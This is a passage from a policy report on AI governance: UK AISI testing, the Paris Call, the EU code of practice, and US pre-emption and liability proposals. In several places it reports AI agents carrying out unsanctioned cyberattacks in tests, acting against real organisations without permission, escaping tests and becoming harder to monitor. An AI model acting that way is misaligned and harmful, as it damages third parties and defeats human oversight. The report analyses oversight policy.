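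Having both relationships in one department could create a conflict of interest. A minister who hopes that OpenAI will build a data centre in Britain might not welcome a damaging report on its latest model. AISI's publications in 2026 are some evidence against this worry. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack of the same kind.

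The October study followed an accident at AISI. During a routine cyber test, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI disclosed the incident, which was more public disclosure than the secret American framework would require of a developer, and later changed its security. The accident also shows that giving a government a powerful model to test carries some risk.

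### What the tests found in the Astra models

AISI used this access to test three OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into, and published the results on 1 December 2026. AISI spent five months building the range, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak point for the model to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

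| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its ranges before. As recently as April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

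Real attackers would face more obstacles than the models did. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses in public versions, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results therefore show what the models can do if someone steals them or gets round their safeguards, not how easily an ordinary customer could use one to break into a company.

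Without OpenAI's cooperation, AISI could not have run this test on GPT-6.2 Astra before release, let alone with the safeguards off, and the public would have had to take OpenAI's word for the model's abilities. The information AISI gained is a real benefit of the arrangement, and it is the sort that governments have traditionally sought from corporatist bargains.

### Whether AISI can delay a release

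AISI has no legal power to delay a release. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later. If AISI had found a serious problem on the last day of testing, OpenAI would have had only a few days to fix it without delaying the launch, and could have ignored AISI's advice.

The company decides whether to stop a model and has its own procedures for doing so. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as intended and could block its internal use. No public document gives an AISI result the same effect.

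AISI's findings could still influence a release through the company's own rules. If AISI found that a model had passed a danger threshold, the developer would have to apply stronger safeguards or break its published framework. AISI's findings did not have this effect on GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI had already rated the model's cyber risk "Critical", the highest level, and AISI's results supported that rating. Under the Seoul pledge, the remaining question was whether OpenAI's safeguards reduced the risk enough. AISI cannot determine this by testing a model with its safeguards switched off, although its separate attempts to defeat safeguards may help.

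AISI also has some influence through publishing its results, but in this case it did not publish them until roughly two weeks after the launch, when the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences. AISI may have had good reasons to wait, since publishing details of an unreleased model could breach a company's confidence and lead it to withdraw access. Still, network defenders would have benefited from an earlier warning. AISI is better placed to tell the government and the public about upcoming models than to hold them back.

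### Britain's delayed law

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister whose government founded AISI, said before the Bletchley summit that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech in July 2024, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the aim in softer terms but did not list a bill.

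In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within the next year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and he had postponed it until at least the following parliamentary session. No bill had appeared by the end of 2025, and AISI still tests models under voluntary agreements.

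The sequence looks like a corporatist bargain, though there is no public evidence that either side made its actions conditional on the other's. Developers gave AISI their models and signed agreements with the department, while the government delayed a law. Anthropic signed its memorandum in the same month that news of the delay came out, but the timing is weak evidence of a bargain because so much else was happening.

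Trump had just returned to office and opposed strict regulation of AI, and British ministers wanted a good relationship with him. They also hoped for investment from many more technology companies than the few whose models AISI was testing. Musicians, publishers and others in the creative industries were fighting the government over the use of their work to train AI, and any AI bill would have given their supporters in Parliament another chance to amend copyright law.

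The order of events also counts against a direct exchange. Developers had promised access in 2023, under a government with no plans to legislate, and AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 while Kyle was publicly promising a law. The companies evidently did not need the law to be delayed in order to cooperate. They also had less reason than the European carmakers to offer concessions for a postponement, because the bill would mainly have required what they were already doing, although it would have removed their freedom to stop.

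More plausibly, cooperation made the law seem less urgent, because ministers could point to working tests when asked why they had not legislated. If so, the threat of law weakened and the companies gained regulatory latitude as a side effect of cooperation, without having to negotiate for it.

### The Paris Call

Britain joined another voluntary agreement in November 2026. President Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November, partly by video, that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the first signatories:

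- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs
- **Civil society and research groups:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri

A day later, the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but not Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions. Google and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments, so by this measure the Paris Call covers less of the frontier than Seoul did.

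Its promise on outside testing is heavily hedged. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets AISI test its models could keep the promise without changing anything, and a company that decided outside testing was not appropriate for its next model could arguably keep it too.

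In another, stricter passage, the signatories jointly commit to comply with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent evaluation. How much this would require depends on how demanding a country's standards for frontier models are, and it would require very little in a country that had none.

The Paris Call goes further than the Seoul commitments in some respects. Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which matters because several of the accidents in 2026 happened before release. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, but they agreed only to strengthen existing arrangements for reporting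 serious incidents and to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

None of these promises has a deadline, whereas the Seoul signatories at least had to publish something before a particular summit. The Paris Call also sets no common limits on risk, two and a half years after governments at Seoul said they would work on proposals for them. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked enforcement power. That seems fair, since the text sets no dates for companies to meet and no penalty for breaking their word.

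SaferAI signed the Paris Call even though its researchers had given the companies' frameworks such low scores. With SaferAI and the other research groups as supporters, the Paris Call comes closer to having a counterweight than the White House accord did. But the text gives these groups no power to inspect a model or object to a release.

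## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union already has the kind of law that Britain put off. Its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets legal duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. Developers that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, and model developers had more direct access to them than other participants did.

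### How the code relates to the Act

A general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks. Under Article 53 of the Act, every company that puts such a model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

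The Act presumes that a model belongs in this higher group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The experts who drafted the code's safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models. In a statement issued with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

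The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to the higher group. The European Commission describes the code as guidance that adds nothing to the duties in the Act. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, but those that do not sign it must show compliance another way.

The code needed official approval to have this effect. Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act required the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) and a board of member states' representatives to assess whether the code covered the legal duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that they found it adequate. The European Union's *Recital 117* let the Commission write common rules itself if the experts did not finish the code in time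 or if it was inadequate.

Developers therefore had a good reason to help. Unlike the European carmakers, who had bargained to prevent a law, the AI developers already faced one. They could still influence the details, which officials would probably write without them if the talks failed.

### How the experts drafted it

The AI Office appointed the thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Anyone with a relevant interest could apply to take part, and participants included developers, other businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting, and the Commission later put the total number of participants at more than 1,400. They sent over 1,600 written comments, and the experts also drew on 40 workshops.

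| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening meeting |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for model developers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code |

After each draft, the working groups met online and participants had about two weeks to comment in writing. Developers could do both, and they also had their own workshops with the chairs in every round. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the Commission invited them separately because they were the "main addressees" of the code.

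The workshops gave developers an early advantage because they met the chairs as a group before there was a draft. The chairs based the first draft on a public consultation and the October workshop, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The working groups discussed the text only after it was published, so most other participants were reacting to an existing draft.

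### The complaint about access

Two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, criticized this arrangement in a report on 30 April 2025. They concluded from interviews with people involved and from lobbying papers that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI (Euronews, 2025). The US government had also written to the Commission to oppose the code.

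The Commission itself announced the separate workshops, so the main fact behind the complaint is not in dispute. The number of participants is also a poor measure of how much influence each had. In the working groups for the second draft, people could speak, put questions to the chairs and answer polls, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. If 1,000 participants had been divided evenly among the four groups, and everyone had spoken in a two-hour meeting, each person would have had less than half a minute. A workshop for a few dozen developers would have allowed a real discussion.

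The Commission said that developers needed a separate forum because the code was mainly for them, and that the AI Office was ensuring that the discussions were transparent. In March 2025, before the campaigners published their report, the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations and downstream companies, which build products on other firms' models, to additional discussions, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). This suggests that the chairs saw some need to balance the developers' workshops, but by then two of the three rounds of drafting were over.

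In June the campaigners filed a separate complaint with the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. They said that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). They told Table.Media that the Commission had not responded to their earlier criticism (*GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

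Access late in the drafting may have mattered more than the workshops. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. Their article is an opinion piece opposing the companies' demands. The last public draft was more than three months old by then, so other participants could not have seen or answered any changes the companies obtained.

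### What changed between drafts

Earlier work on the code had included key performance indicators, which are set measures of whether a signatory is keeping its promises. In one of the clearest changes, the chairs dropped these indicators in March 2025 and told participants not to expect them in the final version. The chairs "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

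The final safety chapter has no such indicators, but its reporting rules are detailed. A company must give the AI Office all the test results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks, explain how it ran the tests, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. A regulator could learn more from this than from a short list of indicators. Outsiders probably lost something, because the full reports go to the AI Office, and common indicators would have let them compare companies.

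The change came soon after lobbying by at least one developer. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". This is weak evidence that Meta or any other company got the indicators removed, because Meta was objecting to the draft in general and the chairs were weighing hundreds of written comments, including 354 on the first draft. A company that simply wanted less scrutiny would also have had little reason to ask for stricter reporting.

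The number of commitments for the most advanced models also fell, from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final chapter. The number of commitments is a poor measure of how demanding the code is, because many of the final chapter's requirements are in detailed measures and appendices. The rule on outside evaluators, for example, is in an appendix.

### What the safety and security chapter requires

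A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to the following process for each of its most advanced models:

1. **Write a framework.** The company describes how it will manage severe risks. For the main ones, it defines measurable levels of danger, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.
2. **Assess the model.** It tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how serious that harm would be.
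3. **Decide whether to go ahead.** It continues with the development, release or use of the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail.
4. **Report to the AI Office.** It explains this decision in a report that it submits by the time of release. It normally updates the report on its most capable models every six months.
5. **Watch for problems.** It monitors the model after release, gives outside researchers free access to it, and reports serious incidents.

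The company also has to protect the model from theft and make particular executives responsible for managing its risks.

Under the code, as under the Seoul commitments of 2024, each company decides how much risk is acceptable. But a signatory of the code has to justify that decision to a regulator and set measurable danger levels. Measurable levels should prevent some of the vagueness that SaferAI found in the companies' own frameworks, though a company could still set them too high.

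Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) identifies two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if its model is comparably safe to one that has already proved safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception could become a loophole because the company does the searching itself, though it has to explain to the AI Office why the exception applied.

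If researchers with access to the model after its release follow certain rules, the company may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

The deadlines for a first report on a serious incident run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
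| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Neither White House pledge has deadlines like these. But the incident reports are not public. A company publishes only summaries of its framework and model reports, and only "as necessary".

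Some of the chapter's terms are generous to developers. A company can deliver the full model report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith, though it must send a shorter version without delay. A company also does not have to protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one, which makes sense because a thief would gain little.

### Who signed and what they gain

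Twenty-one companies had signed the whole code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many smaller European firms. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta had not signed, and neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek, two of the leading Chinese developers.

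Signatories mainly gain simpler supervision. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that officials will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A company that has not signed must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the AI Act, for instance by comparing them with the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies.

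The Commission also gave signatories time to adjust. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, only three weeks after the code was published. For the first year, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. It could not fine anyone during that year, so it gave up little by promising this. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

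A signatory can withdraw at any time. This is a less serious weakness than it would be in most voluntary agreements, because a company that left the code would still have every duty in the Act and would have to find another way to prove that it was meeting them.

### Enforcement powers from August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The limit would be €1.2 billion for a developer with a turnover of €40 billion and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million.

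The European Commission has to follow a published procedure before it imposes a fine. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, covers how officials open a case, choose independent experts and get access to a model. The developer can see the file and reply to preliminary findings. This procedure is much slower than the American directive that took Anthropic's models off the market in June, but developers can read the rules in advance and know how to contest a decision.

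The AI Office may not have enough staff. About 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety some months before enforcement began, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who wrote the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had recruited leading specialists by paying salaries that were unusually high for government, although it had no regulation to enforce.

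The EU has amended the Act since the code appeared, but it has not changed the duties of model developers. The amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028. They also ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, as described in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on the planned date.

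### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and companies with the most advanced models received extra requests about systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. He is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, so he saw this from their side.

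By then the Commission was under pressure to act on the accidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. An association of smaller European technology firms complained that Europe had met the intrusion at Hugging Face with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

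OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

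On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or a fine under these rules.

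Any case could depend on the Act's exemption for research. Both incidents happened during testing, which lawyers doubt the Act covers. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

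The code was meant to cover development as well as release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market, and to report a serious cyberattack within five days. But the Commission has always said that the code adds nothing to the Act. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the two companies may have promised more about testing than the Commission can enforce.

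### Did the industry write its own rules?

Critics can reasonably argue that the code favored developers. Developers had private workshops with the code's chairs from the start, and a few large companies reportedly had further access near the end. The code lets each company set its own risk limits and write the main account of its own safety. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the other two, which suggests that it found the safety rules easier to accept than those on copyright and transparency. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published safety frameworks, so part of the safety chapter described work they were already doing.

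The code still differs from private interest government, in which an industry association writes rules and disciplines its members. Independent experts wrote the code, civil society groups could comment on three drafts, and public authorities had to approve the result. The signatories have a joint task force, but the AI Office chairs it. By contrast, one of the signatories reportedly drafted the White House accord of 2026.

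Co-regulation, in which companies contribute their knowledge and a public authority keeps legal control, is therefore a more accurate description of the code. Some private consultation was probably unavoidable, because in 2024 few people outside the leading companies knew how to test such models. Developers still had more access than others, and nobody can fully judge the effect without records of the last months of drafting. Even if developers weakened the code, they did not change the duties in the Act. The Commission can also revisit the code, and the AI Office must review it at least every two years.

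That control depends on whether officials can check what companies tell them. In an open letter in late 2026, three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify test results and the amount of computing power companies use. The AI Office did reject the first documents from OpenAI and Anthropic as insufficient, but it will have to test some of the models itself to find out whether a report that looks complete is also accurate.

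## Larger trades proposed in the United States: pre-emption, liability, shares and military contracts

The developers that signed the European code already had a law to comply with. In the United States, where Congress has passed no such law, developers and policy writers have proposed larger trades, in which companies would accept testing or audits in return for relief from state laws or lawsuits. OpenAI has also reportedly offered the government some of its shares. Several of these proposals specify what each side would give, unlike the White House pledges. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to accept terms it did not want, and the dispute went to court.

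### How Congress can displace state laws

Federal law overrides state law under the US Constitution, so Congress can pre-empt state AI rules, usually by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a particular subject. The president cannot do this by executive order alone, according to *The Coming AI Preemption War*, an analysis by the law firm Manatt.

Pre-emption is an unusual concession because it takes power from the states, which are not a party to the deal, and none from the federal government. The public may lose little if strong federal rules replace the state ones, but Congress can also remove state rules without replacing them. A 2025 budget bill would have done roughly that through a moratorium on state AI laws, originally set to last ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the bill, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*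 (2026) recounts.

### OpenAI's offers of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 OpenAI (2025) sent the White House a plan for a "voluntary partnership". Companies would give the government access to their models and share what they had learned, in exchange for relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. OpenAI argued that state laws would help Chinese competitors, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that pre-emption would need an act of Congress.

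The figure of 781 exaggerates the burden because it counts proposed bills, and most bills never pass. The only bill OpenAI named in its request for pre-emption was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed six months earlier.

By June 2026 OpenAI was offering much more. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that Congress copy several states' safety laws into federal law, strengthen the role of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, and then pre-empt the state laws.

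| Subject | Offer of March 2025 | Offer of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Voluntary | Compulsory before release for the most capable models, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise |
| Outside audits | Not in the offer | Every year for large developers |
| State frontier laws | Pre-empted for companies that take part | Pre-empted in general, with federal rules in their place |
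| Protection from lawsuits | For companies that take part | No "blanket safe harbors" |
| Government power to block a model | None | None, though CAISI could recommend changes |

State laws probably explain part of this change. In early 2025 OpenAI was trying to prevent laws that did not yet exist. A year later California and New York had passed theirs, so similar federal duties would add little to OpenAI's obligations. The models had also become more capable, and OpenAI wrote that it saw early signs of AI speeding up AI development, so it may have wanted more oversight regardless of the state laws.

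The most valuable part of the 2026 offer is compulsory testing, which no state law required and CAISI could not demand. But OpenAI also asked for a deadline, after which a developer could release its model without penalty even if CAISI had not finished testing it. CAISI's budget would therefore limit how many models were tested before release. If it had the staff to test four models in a given period and companies submitted six, two could be released untested.

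The proposed rule on reporting accidents covers only "deployed models", so it might not have applied to the intrusion at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model. OpenAI separately proposed outside assessments of how developers use and monitor models internally, which could fill some of that gap.

### Other developers and the state laws

In 2025 Google also asked for federal policy to pre-empt what it called a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier development, TechTarget reported. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the ten-year moratorium in The New York Times, and the company endorsed California's SB 53 before it became law. Musk's xAI challenged a state law in court. The industry had no association to settle these differences, so nobody could offer Congress a deal on behalf of all the companies.

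California and New York were the first states to pass laws on the catastrophic risks of frontier models, according to *The new frontier* by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan. Illinois followed in 2026, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts all three laws as enacted. The laws apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Large developers must publish a safety framework. Developers must also report on new models, and they must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires outside audits.

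The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and the other two states can fine it up to $3 million for repeat violations. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is far higher for a large developer.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state bills, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Pre-empting the existing laws would therefore spare developers little more than some paperwork and conflicting deadlines. Pre-emption would be worth much more to them if it also stopped states from passing stricter laws later.

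### The administration and Congress

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, set out ways to discourage and challenge them, and in January 2026 the attorney general announced a task force to bring lawsuits (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). The Commerce Department was supposed to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March but had not published the list by late April, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

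On 24 April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that xAI had filed against Colorado two weeks earlier. This appeared to be the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The order had named only one state law, Colorado's, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes.

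A victory over Colorado would have little effect on the frontier safety laws. Colorado's law concerns discrimination by AI systems, and the government argues that it violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument has no obvious bearing on a duty to report a dangerous accident. The task force was also considering a free-speech challenge to California's frontier law, but Manatt judged that the administration's constitutional theories were fragile or untested.

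The administration wants Congress to go further and bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" in a framework published in March 2026. States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, though states could still regulate how companies sell and use them. In return, developers would face federal rules much like those in the state laws, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Large developers would also have to hire a government-licensed auditor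 every six months. The White House accord does not require auditors to have a government licence.

The draft is stricter than the state laws in that developers would have to report some dangerous incidents even if nobody had been harmed. It is looser in that its definition leaves out a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the state laws include. The line between development and use is unclear. A state law on chatbots might survive pre-emption if it governs how companies offer them to the public, but the Future of Privacy Forum warns that a rule requiring changes to a model's training would be harder to classify.

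LawAI, a research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it without narrowing the pre-emption and strengthening federal powers. Another safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It keeps the audits and incident reports and creates a single national standard for catastrophic risk. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, credited researchers and civil society advocates with improving the earlier draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). If he is right, groups that the White House shut out of its testing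 framework had some influence in the House.

The Senate draft that Stan described in September would have given the public more in exchange for pre-emption, including a government power to block unsafe models, but the talks stalled. Congress had not passed any of these bills by early December 2026, and any still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

The three-year limit in the June draft matters because state legislators are currently a more credible threat to developers than Congress. A company that treated weak federal rules as permission to cut corners would risk stricter state laws once the three years ended. OpenAI's blueprint sets no such limit, so only Congress could correct a weak federal standard.

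### Ball's scheme for certified developers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a different trade. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House on AI, wanted to give developers a reason to accept private oversight by protecting them from some lawsuits. His main inspirations included a paper on competing private regulators by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The scheme would work as follows:

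1. A government commission licenses several private bodies to write safety standards for AI developers. Each has to show that it is independent of the industry.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of these bodies, which certifies it if it meets the standards.
3. The private body audits the developer once a year and can withdraw the certificate.
4. While the developer is certified, people who suffer harm because somebody misused its models cannot sue it for damages. They can still sue if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
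5. The commission reviews the private bodies and can revoke the licence of one that was negligent. All the developers it certified then lose their protection.

The protection would cover only misuse by others. If a developer's own model escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, the victim could still sue. Developers would also remain subject to consumer protection and civil rights laws.

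### Who pays after an attack

Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, which costs the hospital $30 million, and the criminal is never found. Without Ball's scheme, the hospital could sue the developer and would win if it convinced a court that the developer had been careless. Under the scheme, the hospital would have to prove something worse than ordinary carelessness, such as gross negligence. If it couldn't, it would have to absorb the loss or claim on its insurance.

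A certificate would also change the developer's incentives. Without one, if the hospital had a 40 per cent chance of winning, the attack would cost the developer $12 million on average, so it would make sense to spend up to that much on a safeguard that prevented it. With a certificate, the safeguard would save the developer nothing in damages, and its adoption would depend on the private body or customers demanding it.

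Germany's 1884 accident insurance law also replaced lawsuits, but it compensated the injured. Ball's scheme gives the hospital nothing in exchange. He points out that only about half the money awarded in these lawsuits reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the US compensation programme for vaccine injuries. This is a good argument for a compensation fund, but Ball does not propose one.

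### Objections to the scheme, and Ball's replies

Ball rejects the objection that developers should pay for the harm their products make possible. He says nobody expects a telephone company to compensate the victims of every fraud committed by phone, or a power company to pay when a criminal uses electricity. Because intelligence is useful for almost anything, he argues, a court could find almost any misuse of AI foreseeable. Judges and juries with no technical expertise would then write the safety standards case by case, and victims would sue whichever company had the most money.

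The comparison is only partly convincing. A power company cannot supply electricity that works only for lawful uses, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse many dangerous requests. Ball also acknowledges that many industries with this protection are heavily regulated. The commission he proposes would license the private bodies but would not have broad powers to write rules itself.

Developers might also choose the most lenient private body, whereas German firms could not choose their accident insurer. Ball argues that revoking a body's licence removes protection from all its clients, so a careful company would not want to share a lax certifier with a careless one. But officials could be reluctant to use such a severe sanction. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used the same body, one company's failure could expose all three to lawsuits.

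The private bodies would also need to recruit people from the industry, some of whom might own shares in the companies they were checking. Ball suggests making staff sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards and limiting their share of the workforce. He is also willing to limit the protection, perhaps to incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage. Above that level, the developer might lose its protection, or courts might presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

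Ball's exchange remains a proposal, though legislators have taken up part of it. A 2026 Virginia law orders a study of licensed private verifiers; earlier versions of the bill would have created the licences. The Great American AI Act would also license auditors, but it would make audits compulsory for large developers, so protection from lawsuits would not be needed to persuade them to take part. OpenAI asked for liability protection in 2025 but now opposes blanket immunity, so the exchange lacks one of its most obvious supporters.

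### Shares for the government

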